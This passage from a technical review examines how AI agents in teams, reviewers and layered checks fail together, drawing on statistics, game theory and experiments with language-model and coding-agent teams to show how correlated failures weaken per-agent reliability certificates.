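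The effect of partial sharing is less predictable. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a quorum that needs two of its three workers to satisfy their contracts. Each worker does so 61% of the time, the rate they measured for copies of one model, so ε = 0.39. If the workers fail independently, the quorum fails with probability 0.338. This rises to about 0.37, a relative increase of nearly 10%, under a joint distribution they constructed to match the measured correlation between workers.

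They warn that this second figure is an illustration, not a bound, because individual rates and pairwise correlations don't determine the probability of a triple failure. With a correlation of 0.58, the low end of what they measured, each pair of workers fails together on about 29% of tasks, and all three can fail together on anywhere from 19% to 29%. The quorum fails when at least two workers fail, so its failure probability is 3 × 0.29 minus twice the triple-failure rate, which is between 0.29 and 0.49. That range includes the independent value, 0.338, so the pairwise data can't show whether dependence helps or hurts this quorum. Adding measured failure rates for groups of three to their certificate can narrow the range.

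Dependence can help even when the distribution isn't contrived. Suppose a common event defeats all three workers on 10% of tasks, and on the rest each worker fails independently with probability 0.322, which keeps ε at 0.39. The quorum then fails with probability 0.320, slightly less than under independence, because the third failure in each common event does no extra damage.

When identical voters fail independently on any given task, variation in difficulty across tasks can only raise the majority's error rate if the per-agent error rate ε is below one quarter, and can only lower it if ε is above three quarters. Between those values, the direction depends on how difficulty varies. Agents certified at a 5% error rate are well below one quarter, so shared difficulty makes their team less safe.

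### Is it conservative to assume independence?

One defense of multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent is that any error will be on the safe side. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* makes a version of this argument about its own design, in which one layer checks an agent's plan, a second checks the surroundings and a third controls the agent's movements. The paper argues that if the layers share a language model, assuming independence would overestimate joint failure and make its safety bounds "valid but potentially too conservative".

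That is correct if joint failure means that at least one layer fails, since the design counts as safe only when all three layers hold. It is backwards if joint failure means that all three fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, for two positively dependent agents, the independence product understates the reliability of a series team, which fails if either agent fails, and overstates the reliability of a redundant team, which fails only if both do.

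Even for a series team, the independence assumption is conservative only if failures are positively associated, as Li's second distribution shows. An operator can avoid relying on this condition by using the union bound, which is 15% for three agents at 5% each. Assuming independence lowers that only to 14.3%. However, ignoring helpful dependence can lead to unnecessarily strict limits on each stage, and Li points out that stages held to such limits refer more cases to human analysts, who are already short of time.

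The three-layer design also shows how a bound for a series team can distract from the danger of total failure. In the paper's worked example, the layers fail on 5%, 10% and 8% of tasks. These rates add up to a failure probability of at most 23%, so safety is at least 77%. The paper then raises this floor by adding the co-failure rate of each pair of layers. The result is 78.5% if every pair fails together on 0.5% of tasks, 83% at 2%, and 86% at 3%. The paper cautions that a higher co-failure rate makes this figure look better while the true risk to the system increases.

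Whether shared failures increase the risk depends on whether an accident requires just one layer to fail or all of them. If each layer's own failure rate stays the same, sharing more failures lowers the chance that at least one layer fails but raises the chance that all of them fail together. The first layer fails on 5% of tasks, so if it fails together with each of the other two on 3%, all three must fail together on at least 1%. That rate could be as high as 3%, whereas independence predicts 0.04%. For anyone who counts on one layer to catch what another misses, the relevant figure is this joint failure rate, not the 86%.

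The 86% is also too high as a measure of series safety. A task on which all three layers fail is counted three times in the sum of the failure rates and three times in the sum of the pair rates, so subtracting the second sum from the first leaves it out. Li proves that for three or more agents this subtraction gives a lower limit on the chance that at least one fails, but a safety guarantee needs an upper limit. In the worked example, a co-failure rate of 2% gives a supposed safety floor of 83.0%, which is above the paper's exact value of 82.6%, based on an assumed triple-failure rate. At 3%, no joint distribution with these rates can be more than 85% safe. Li's valid alternative subtracts only enough pair rates to link all the agents without forming a loop, which for three layers means two of the three. This gives safety floors of 81% at a co-failure rate of 2% and 83% at 3%.

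## Deviations that are harmless one at a time and harmful together

So far we have taken the failure rule as given, but a tester may have to discover it. With three agents, A, B and C, the tester might make one deviate on purpose while the other two follow the plan, and record what the team loses. Suppose the team has enough slack to absorb one deviation per task but loses $10,000 whenever two or more agents deviate. The tester makes A deviate, then B, then C, and correctly records a loss of zero each time. A tester who adds these results to predict the loss from joint deviations would also get zero, when the actual loss is $10,000.

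If each agent deviates on 5% of tasks, the team loses an average of $72.50 per task when deviations are independent and $158 under the common-source mixture with ρ = 0.2. In terms of the loss L, these are 0.00725L and 0.0158L. Even though the tester knows the solo effects and marginal rates exactly, they can't tell which figure is right.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the part that solo tests leave out non-separable safety coupling. It is the change in expected safety cost when several agents change their actions together, minus the sum of the changes each would cause alone with everyone else's actions held fixed. When A, B and C all deviate, the coupling is L − 0 = L. In a series team, where any single deviation already raises the safety cost by L, it is L − 3L = −2L, so adding up solo effects would overstate the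 harm. Zhu and colleagues estimate these costs with a neural network that predicts the future safety cost of a joint action, so the accuracy of the calculated coupling depends on the accuracy of that network.

### Which joint probabilities matter

Let D_A equal 1 on tasks where A deviates and 0 on all others, and likewise for B and C. The loss on any task is then

L × (D_A·D_B + D_A·D_C + D_B·D_C − 2·D_A·D_B·D_C).

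Averaged over tasks, this is L times the earlier formula for the probability that at least two agents fail, which is the sum of the three pair rates minus twice the triple rate. The 5% rates don't appear in this formula and only limit the expected loss to between 0 and 0.075L.

The same expansion works for any loss that depends on which agents deviate. If the team loses nothing when everyone follows the plan, each agent's coefficient is its solo loss, meaning the team's loss when only that agent deviates. A pair's coefficient is the loss when both deviate minus their two solo losses. The triple's coefficient is the loss when all three deviate minus the three solo losses and the three pair coefficients.

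| Loss when one, two or three agents deviate | Coefficient of each agent | Coefficient of each pair | Coefficient of the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0, L, L | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 0, L, 3L | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, L | 0 | 0 | +1 |

An operator needs the joint probability of every group with a nonzero coefficient. In the third row, the three pair rates are enough. In the last row, only the triple rate matters, and a tester who made every pair deviate would find no harm, just as a tester who made each agent deviate alone would find none in the second row. A team of ten agents has 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 groups of two or more, which is too many to test in practice. An operator who knows how the agents' work fits together can rule many of them out, for example when two agents share no budget, data or output.

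### Proofs that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this for agents' capabilities. The proof uses two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability, f, and one rule, that anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. For example, u₁ might be access to customer records and u₂ the ability to send email outside the company. If one agent has u₁ and another has u₂, neither can reach f alone, but together they can. Spera also shows that this can't happen if every rule has a single input, because anything the pair could reach would then be within reach of one of them alone. A rule with several inputs corresponds to a pair or triple term in the loss.

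For larger teams, Spera defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of capabilities that leads to something forbidden, but no longer does if any one of them is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include such a set.

Spera assumes the agents pool everything they have, never lose a capability and can always apply a rule whose inputs they hold. Many real teams restrict what agents can pass to each other, so some of the combinations this criterion flags could not occur in those teams. The framework's safety theorems are deterministic, so they can show that a combination is dangerous but not how often it arises. Spera found rules with several inputs in 42.6% of recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, but that figure includes ordinary dependencies, such as a step that needs two earlier results, and is not a rate of harm.

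Errors in data can combine in the same way. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies a gate that decides whether an agent may act on a record received from a tool. In its example, the agent tries to approve a transaction using a record with the source label "credit check" and a risk score of 0.46. The highest acceptable score is 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions screen. The label may be out of date, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher than recorded.

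If only the score is wrong, the true score is at most 0.56, which is below the limit of 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the limit is 0.52, and the score of 0.46 is still below it. If both are wrong, the true score can be as high as 0.56 while the limit is 0.52, so the agent should not approve the transaction. Every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both separate checks and fails the combined one. This range is 0.08 wide because its width is the smaller of the difference between the limits (0.08) and the possible error in the score (0.10).

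Delattre and colleagues found that between 3.5% and 12% of records fell in such a range, depending on the setting. One setting used French social-housing rules, in which the income ceiling varies by zone. A double error on any record in the range would do harm, but they did not measure how often double errors occur on such records in deployed agents. Their own gate is stricter because it checks every plausible label and, under each, the whole range of possible scores. The exact version let through 57% of decisions in a payments data set without human review.

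Both errors in this proof occur in one record that one agent reads. The proof covers the worst case within stated limits and doesn't assign probabilities. It also applies to a team if one agent supplies the label and another supplies the score. A tester could then certify each agent with the other's output held correct and still miss the harmful combination.

Game theorists have long separated one deviator from several. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, points out that this guarantees nothing when two players deviate together, as they might if one person controls both a laptop and a phone on the same network. (In the terms used here, that person is a common cause.)

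Brenguier works with equilibria that hold against coalitions. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of k players can benefit one of its members by changing strategies. It is t-immune if no coalition of t players can make the others worse off, and a looser version allows the others to lose up to a fixed amount r. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient but not necessarily immune.

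Agents in a cooperative team share one payoff, whereas Brenguier's players each have their own, so immunity is the property that matters for the team. The team with slack for one deviation is 1-immune but not 2-immune. If we treat each task as a separate game, the expected loss of a t-immune team is at most its largest possible loss times the probability that more than t agents deviate. The operator therefore still needs a joint probability for coalitions of more than t agents.

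Immunity is demanding because it must hold even if the deviators do the worst they can, and most accidents are milder than that. It can also be hard to establish. Brenguier shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a robust equilibrium exists when strategies may use both memory and chance.

### What certified policy smoothing covers

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made what they describe as the first attempt to certify a cooperative team of trained policies. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2023. They wanted to know how much a disturbance could alter the agents' observations without changing what the agents do. For one state of the environment, the method works as follows:

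1. Add random noise to every agent's observation and record the action that each agent chooses. Mu and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times.
2. Make each agent's most frequent action its official choice. This creates a new, "smoothed" policy, and the certificate applies to this policy only.
3. For each agent, use the counts to calculate a lower limit p₁ on the probability of the most frequent action and an upper limit p₂ on the probability of the runner-up. The agent's certified radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.128, and no disturbance up to that size can change the agent's action.
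4. Take the smallest radius in the team as the radius for the whole team.

Per-agent certificates do give a joint guarantee against small disturbances. If a single fault disturbs every agent's observation by no more than the smallest certified radius, all the agents keep their actions, whether or not the disturbances are independent. The radius doesn't measure how often larger disturbances reach several agents at once, or whether the agents' usual actions are good.

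Each radius has some probability α of being wrong, and these chances add up across the N agents. Mu and colleagues think the usual correction, dividing α by N, is too strict. Instead, they weight each agent's statistical test by the agent's importance and limit the expected share of wrong certificates among those they issue. The minimum in step 4 excludes agents that fail the test, so the final radius covers only those that pass.

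Mu and colleagues measure an agent's importance by changing its action, keeping the others' actions fixed, and calculating how much the expected team reward falls. In the team that can absorb one deviation, every agent's importance is zero because no single deviation lowers the reward.

The same weights affect the certificate for the team's total reward, which is computed by a tree search. When an agent fails its weighted test, the search follows both the agent's first and second choices of action and continues along each path to the end of the game. The certified minimum is the lowest total reward on any path. In one game with four agents, the certified minimum at the highest noise level was 14.0 for one of the training methods. A standard attack reduced the reward to 14.4, so the bound was nearly tight.

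But if every agent's importance is zero, the search never branches. It follows the agents' first choices and doesn't try two second choices together. Its result holds only for disturbances too small to change any agent's action, and the largest such disturbance may be zero. An importance measure that changed two agents' actions at once would at least detect harm from pairs of deviations.

The method dates from when researchers tested small teams in simple games. It doesn't transfer easily to language-model agents because it needs observations that testers can change by a small numerical amount. Delattre and colleagues use smoothing for the numerical fields of a record but consider it infeasible for classifiers that read a language model's transcript, because text is discrete and small changes can alter its meaning.

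### Exact predictions for each agent, wrong predictions for the team

Engineers can also train a team in a learned simulator, called a world model, so that the agents make most of their mistakes there. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, October 2026) examines how much the safety costs in such a simulator can differ from the real ones. Its world model takes the team's current state and actions, predicts a distribution for each agent's next state, and draws the next states independently.

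They measure the error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that

team error ≤ η + sum of the per-agent errors,

where η is the distance between the true joint distribution and independent draws with the same individual probabilities. If every per-agent prediction is exact, the sum is zero and the team error is exactly η. Better predictions for individual agents can't reduce it any further.

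The two agents from the first section's table show how large η can be. If they share every failure, neither ever fails alone. A simulator that drew their outcomes independently would have exactly one of them fail on 950 of the 10,000 tasks. The error is therefore 0.095, even though the simulator predicts each agent's failure rate exactly.

The model takes the team's current state into account, so if that state reveals that a task is hard, the model can raise both agents' predicted failure rates and reproduce much of the overlap in their failures. η includes only the correlation that the current state and actions don't explain, such as when an outage hits both agents without warning.

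Shmueli and Shperberg use this result to calculate a safety margin, the amount by which simulated cost must be below a limit to guarantee that real cost is also below it. Over their 14 simulated steps, the margin includes 83.2 times the team error, in units of the highest possible cost per step. In the same units, simulated and real cost can differ by at most 13.1, whatever the model. An average error of 0.095 would add 7.9 to the margin, and an error above 0.16 would make the margin useless because it would exceed that maximum difference. They couldn't estimate the error from their logs precisely enough to show that it was below 0.16.

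When they compared simulated and real costs directly, the simulated costs were too low in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which they give percentages. They didn't measure η separately, so correlation may account for much of this gap or very little of it. Their training method sets the penalty for unsafe behavior from the costs of real episodes, in which the whole team acts together, so it doesn't rely on the margin.

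### Several altered agents at once

Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra safety cost when a disturbance alters the observations of m agents. The bound for a single step is proportional to the size of the disturbance and to m². The bound for a whole episode has a further term that grows with m³ and with the square of the disturbance. The one-step bound for three agents is therefore nine times the bound for one, whereas adding up three single-agent bounds would give only three times that bound.

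Measured harm grew much more slowly than the quadratic upper bound allows. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, altering three agents did between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much harm as altering one, depending on how the team was trained. The harm was less than additive in three of the four teams and slightly more than additive in the fourth. But they chose the altered agents at random and reported averages, which could hide one pair that is particularly dangerous together.

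They also prove that the unaltered agents can cancel the cost of a small harmful change by adjusting their own actions, as long as those actions still affect the cost. This is one way a team can have slack for a single deviation. The slack disappears if the agents that would have compensated also deviate, which a common cause can make happen.

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first version August 2025) trains agents to compensate for each other's faults. During training, a controller called the Switcher decides which agent malfunctions and when. The faulty agent then acts at random or does as much damage as it can, and the others learn to respond. The Switcher is penalized for each malfunction, so it learns to trigger them when they do the most harm. The method improved teams' final performance by up to 116.7%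 in simulated StarCraft battles.

Mguni and colleagues prove that this training converges to the best response to the worst faults the Switcher can cause, although the proofs cover simpler learners than the neural networks in their experiments. The Switcher can override only one agent at a time, so a team could reach this optimum without ever training on two simultaneous faults, and the proofs don't limit how much harm two such faults could do. Letting the Switcher also override pairs would increase its options at each step from 7 to 22 in a six-agent team, which seems manageable. Adding triples would increase them to 42.

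## Experiments that vary whether agents share a model

Two copies of one model may fail together because they are copies, or because any model would have failed the task. Counting their joint failures can't separate these explanations. An experimenter has to replace one copy with a different model, keep the same kind of task, and see how much of the association between the agents' failures disappears.

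### Replacing one of two agents

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this experiment for their August 2026 preprint. Agent A works on a task and hands its output to agent B, and the team succeeds only if both meet their contracts. An agent fails if it breaks any hard clause of its contract. Six generators produce the tasks, which imitate routine retail and financial work such as order arithmetic, refund rules, transaction limits and watchlist screening. Ordinary code scores every output, so no language model judge adds its own errors.

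Agent A always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Agent B ran the same model in one condition, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor in another, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in a third. Each condition had 6,000 tasks, for a total of 18,000 in the main experiment. Secondary runs with other team layouts and models bring the total to 30,820. The researchers preregistered the main experiment, fixing its hypotheses, sample sizes and grounds for rejection before they collected the results. They recorded these in their own code repository, which they acknowledge is weaker proof than an outside registry.

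| | B runs the same model | B runs another model, same vendor | B runs another model, different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only A fails | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only B fails | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither fails | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Co-failure rate | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Co-failure rate if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.5% |
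| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

With the same model in both places, A failed on 39.4% of tasks and B on 37.2%. Both failed on 2,177 tasks, which is 36.3% of all tasks (the co-failure rate) and 90.0% of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one failed.

The dependence helped this team because it is a series team. It succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected if the agents had failed independently. The dependence would hurt an operator who kept B as a backup, since B succeeded on only 189 of the 2,366 tasks that A failed (8%).

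Giving B a different model cut the odds ratio from 784 to 131 or 107. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a significant drop in all six such comparisons, two in each of three team layouts. But the co-failure rate hardly changed, falling by three percentage points with Gemma and rising by two with Ministral. Ministral is a weaker model that failed on half of all tasks, and it succeeded on just 3% of the tasks that A failed, compared with 13% for Gemma. A replacement whose failures are less correlated with A's can still be a worse backup if it fails more often.

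### Overlap, φ and the odds ratio

The last three rows of the table measure dependence in different ways. Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of tasks on which both agents fail divided by the number on which at least one does. φ is the failure correlation ρ again, here for agents whose failure rates may differ:

φ = (P(both fail) − ε_A ε_B) / √(ε_A(1 − ε_A) ε_B(1 − ε_B)).

The odds ratio divides B's odds of failing after A has failed by its odds of failing after A has succeeded, so a ratio of 1 would mean independence. For the same-model pair, these odds are 2,177 to 189 and 52 to 3,582, which gives a ratio of about 793. The standard correction of adding one half to each count lowers it to 784. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the natural logarithm of the corrected ratio, 6.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.38 to 7.00.

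Overlap and φ both rank the same-vendor pair as less dependent than the different-vendor pair, which would mean that buying from a second vendor makes shared failure worse. The odds ratio gives the opposite order, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The reversal comes from Ministral's high failure rate. In that condition, A failed on 2,355 tasks and B on 3,046, so the overlap could not have exceeded 77% even if B had failed on every task that A did. The measured 73.6% is close to that maximum. With Gemma, the two agents failed about equally often, so the maximum was 97%, and the measured 79.5% was well below it. The maximum possible φ was also lower for the same-vendor pair (0.79) than for the different-vendor pair (0.98).

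The odds ratio has no such ceiling. It stays the same if the number of tasks on which B fails with A and the number on which B fails alone both double, so it can compare pairs whose members fail at different rates. But it depends heavily on the smallest counts in the table, and it doesn't by itself give a failure rate, so an operator who wants to know how often a backup will help needs the four counts.

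Bhardwaj and colleagues had preregistered another measure, Kendall's τ, which for yes-or-no outcomes is twice the covariance. They disclose that they switched to the odds ratio after seeing the reversal. The switch doesn't affect the main result, because τ also fell significantly, from 0.433 for the same-model pair to 0.383 for the different-vendor pair. But it does affect their prediction that dependence would be lower between models from different vendors than between two different models from the same vendor. τ was higher for the different-vendor pair, while the difference in log odds ratio was 0.21, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55.

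They report the vendor comparison as a null result, which is fair, but the data don't show that vendors are irrelevant. The log odds ratios suggest less dependence across vendors in all three team layouts, and in one layout the interval (0.05 to 0.94) excludes zero. Other measures give different results, and each condition is represented by a single model. Any effect could plausibly be small because, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, models from different vendors typically learn from overlapping public data, so changing vendors removes only some of what two agents have in common.

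### What the design can show

The conditions ran one after another on a single day, so something other than the model could have changed between them. A second layout provides a check. In it, three workers receive the same task separately, and code takes the majority answer. Only one worker's model varied, while the other two always ran Mistral Small. If something else had changed, the association between those two should have changed as well, but their odds ratio stayed between 159 and 205, and none of fifteen tests was significant. Those tests apply five statistics to the same three comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen separate comparisons would be. The check would also miss a disturbance that affected only the worker whose model varied.

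The handoff is a more serious complication, because a bad output from A may cause B to fail even if the two share nothing. It can't be the whole explanation, since agents in the layout with three separate workers never see each other's output and still fail together. But the overlap for a same-model pair is lower in that layout, at about 83% compared with 90% in the handoff, and the odds ratio is about 142 compared with 784. Failures passed downstream probably explain some of that gap, though Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim to have separated their effect from that of sharing a model. For redundant teams, whose members usually start from the original task, the 83% figure is the better guide.

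Replacing a model also changes how capable the agent is. This seriously confounds the comparison with Ministral. It affects the comparison with Gemma less, because Gemma happened to fail about as often as Mistral Small in the same position (36.9% against 37.2%). A proper test would match several models on failure rate in advance, which Bhardwaj and colleagues name as the most important next step. The main experiment used three models, all mid-sized and open, so its results can't be used to rank models or vendors in general.

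The experiment doesn't establish how much of this carries over to agents with a certified failure rate of 5%. At a failure rate near 39%, complete sharing can raise the co-failure rate to only about 2.5 times the independence product, and the same-model pair nearly reached that limit. At 5%, the limit is 20 times. Another way to extrapolate is to hold one of the dependence statistics fixed. For the different-vendor pair at a 5% failure rate, this gives a co-failure rate of 3.3% with the odds ratio fixed, 4.1% with φ fixed, and 4.4% with the overlap fixed, compared with 0.25% under independence. The experiment gives no reason to think that any of these statistics stays constant as agents improve.

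These failures may also differ in kind from those of a well-tested agent. An agent that fails on four tasks in ten may be unable to do certain types of task at all, and with only six generators, two or three hard types could account for most of the association. Every agent also had the same limit of 160 output tokens, roughly a hundred words, so all of them would have failed any task that needed more, whatever model they ran. The rare failures left in a well-tested agent could instead be isolated errors that no other agent shares, or outages that affect every agent.

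The nearest thing to evidence on rare failures is a secondary run in which A was xAI's Grok 4.5 and B was still Mistral Small. A failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and B failed on all 33 of those. If the agents failed independently, we would expect about two joint failures. But A again handed its output to B, so A's bad outputs might explain all 33.

The main experiment also doesn't test reviewers, since B does its own part of the job and doesn't check A's. Ghanem proposes a measurement for this case but hasn't carried it out. Testers would divide the rate at which the reviewer misses the builder's faults by the rate at which it misses faults from an unrelated source. A reviewer that misses 60% of the builder's faults and 30% of the others has a ratio of 2. The two sets of faults would have to be equally hard to spot, or the ratio would reflect differences in difficulty as well as shared blind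 spots.

Varun Bhardwaj, who ran the experiment with two independent researchers, is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops AgentAssert, a software library that issues the kind of certificate the preprint proposes. The three declare the conflict of interest and have published the analysis code, but they release the task-by-task logs only on request. They wrote the contracts and the scoring code themselves. A mistake in either could shift every failure rate, but it would not easily produce a difference between conditions, since they all used the same code.

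### Knight and Leveson's test, repeated with coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, a method engineers proposed in the 1970s, in which several versions of a program vote on each output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions in Pascal without communicating. Each version took a set of radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

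*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with the original specification. Five coding tools, running 23 models between them, attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million inputs, where a version counts as failing if any of its 241 output bits is wrong. Twenty-seven of these versions never failed, and only one failed on more than 1,000 inputs, with 10,469 failures.

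There were 429 coincident failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. The ratio looks modest because the one bad version fails so often that it accounts for about three quarters of the coincident failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal versions, independence predicts about three coincident failures, and there were 419. The Rust and Python versions also had 419 each.

The number repeats because many versions failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 versions that ever failed. Of those 121 pairs, 81 crossed languages and 87 crossed coding tools. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions all failing on one set of 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 failing on no others.

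A geometric mistake explains this cluster. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculate the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Models from several vendors made this mistake in all three languages. A smaller group of faults came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

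These versions shared a bug even though they came from different models. They were written from the same specification, and the models probably had much of their training data in common. The experiment produced only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so it can't show how much more often repeated programs from one model would fail together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* then tested majority voting on all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The share with no failures was 56% among single versions and 68% among groups. The paper presents these results as strong evidence for the method.

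More than half of the single-version average, though, comes from the one bad version, which a vote easily overrules. Voting helps much less with the shared bug. On the 419 inputs, 37.5% of single versions fail, and 31% of the groups still fail because any group with two affected members reaches a wrong majority. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail on 419 inputs in a million would both fail on fewer than one in a million. Every admitted version written with OpenAI's Codex tool had no failures, so an operator who picked any of them would have done better than the average group.

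### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

A raw improvement such as 387 to 131 doesn't show how much of the benefit shared failures took away. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, define a measure that does, called redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

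Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, and a vote solves 91% but would solve 95% if failures were independent. Voting has then gained three of a possible seven percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.43. A value of 1 means voting gains as much as it would if failures were independent, 0 means it gains nothing, and a negative value means it lowers the share of problems solved.

Twelve language models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests were discarded, and the rest were formed into groups of three and five. A group solved a problem only if the majority was right on every test. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, with an effectiveness of 0.43 and 0.44 respectively.

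| Members of the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Sharing a model reduces the gain from grouping programs more than sharing a language or a prompt does, and all twelve models gained more from being grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. Mixed groups still achieved less than half of the expected gain (0.44, compared with 0.27 for single-model groups). Part of that shortfall comes from the baseline, which treats every test as equally hard for a given program and so counts variation in difficulty as lost benefit. Because the same baseline applies to both kinds of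 group, the difference between the two figures is better evidence about the effect of sharing a model than either figure alone. That difference may understate the effect, because a group of three counts as mixed even if two of its programs come from one model, and those two can outvote the third.

Effectiveness also depends heavily on which models are paired. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models whose failures were least correlated, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. At the other extreme, groups of five programs from two weak models did slightly worse than their members did alone.

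A group can have high effectiveness without high reliability. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems in groups of three, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. No combination beat the best single model, so Nogueira and colleagues advise measuring the strongest single model before paying for a group. They left out the largest models, partly because of cost. They also expect shared failures to be less common on contest problems than in ordinary work, because contest problems have clearer specifications than most software.

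They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, even though most had made the same mistake. These programs used only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Small differences in the code determined which tests exposed the error. Programs like these can appear to complement each other on one set of tests and then fail together on another, so a low co-failure rate may not hold for inputs other than those tested.

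## Experiments on teams that share beliefs, evidence or influence

Agents that run different models can still fail together. They may draw the same wrong conclusion about a teammate, read the same faulty record, or copy one another's choices. Copying is a particular problem for per-agent certificates because it can also change how often each agent fails.

### Three observers with the same wrong belief

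*Smart Alone, Blind Together* tests coordinators that act on what they believe about their teammates. In task assignment, a coordinator places twelve workers, each of whom follows one of ten hidden rules. In foraging, the coordinator groups six agents by how skilled it believes they are, and a group too weak to collect its food incurs a penalty. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints. Each of the four players follows one of two hidden conventions for reading hints, so one player may play a card after a hint that would lead another to keep it. Each player also holds a belief about which convention each teammate uses.

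The team scores 0 if it does as well as a team that ignores such beliefs, and 1 if it does as well as a team whose beliefs are all correct. A negative score means the team did worse by acting on the beliefs than it would have by ignoring them.

The researchers first injected errors into the observers' beliefs to control how accurate the beliefs were and whether observers erred independently or shared every error. In Hanabi with five lives (the fifth mistake ends the game) and beliefs that were right 70% of the time, the team scored +0.26 with independent errors and −0.09 with shared ones. One observer who reads a teammate correctly can save that teammate's most important cards, but when errors are shared, all observers are wrong at the same time and nobody can save them. Sharing errors lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.35 in all 16 settings with two or more lives.

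The accuracy a team needed to break even also rose as mistakes became more harmful. It went from 66% to 78% in task assignment and from 32% to 64% in foraging. In Hanabi, it went from 62% to 85% as the number of lives fell from five to one.

Five language models then read the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games and named each player's convention. In the table, all three observers are copies of one model. The figures cover only teammates who had received a hint, because a hint was the only evidence about a player's convention.

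| Model | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Opus 5.5 cut a single observer's error rate by nearly two thirds, but it cut the chance that all three observers were wrong by less than half. If the observers' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen by more than 95%.

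The effective number of observers is the number of independent observers, each with the same error rate ε, who would all be wrong equally often. It solves εⁿ = P(all wrong), so

n = ln P(all wrong) / ln ε.

For Claude Opus 5.5, this number is ln 0.090 / ln 0.115 = 1.11. It would be 3 if the three observers' errors were independent and 1 if they shared every error. For agents A, B and C under the common-source mixture with ρ = 0.2, it is 1.53. Unlike the effective committee size used earlier for majority votes, this number describes joint failure directly, so testers have to measure how often all three fail.

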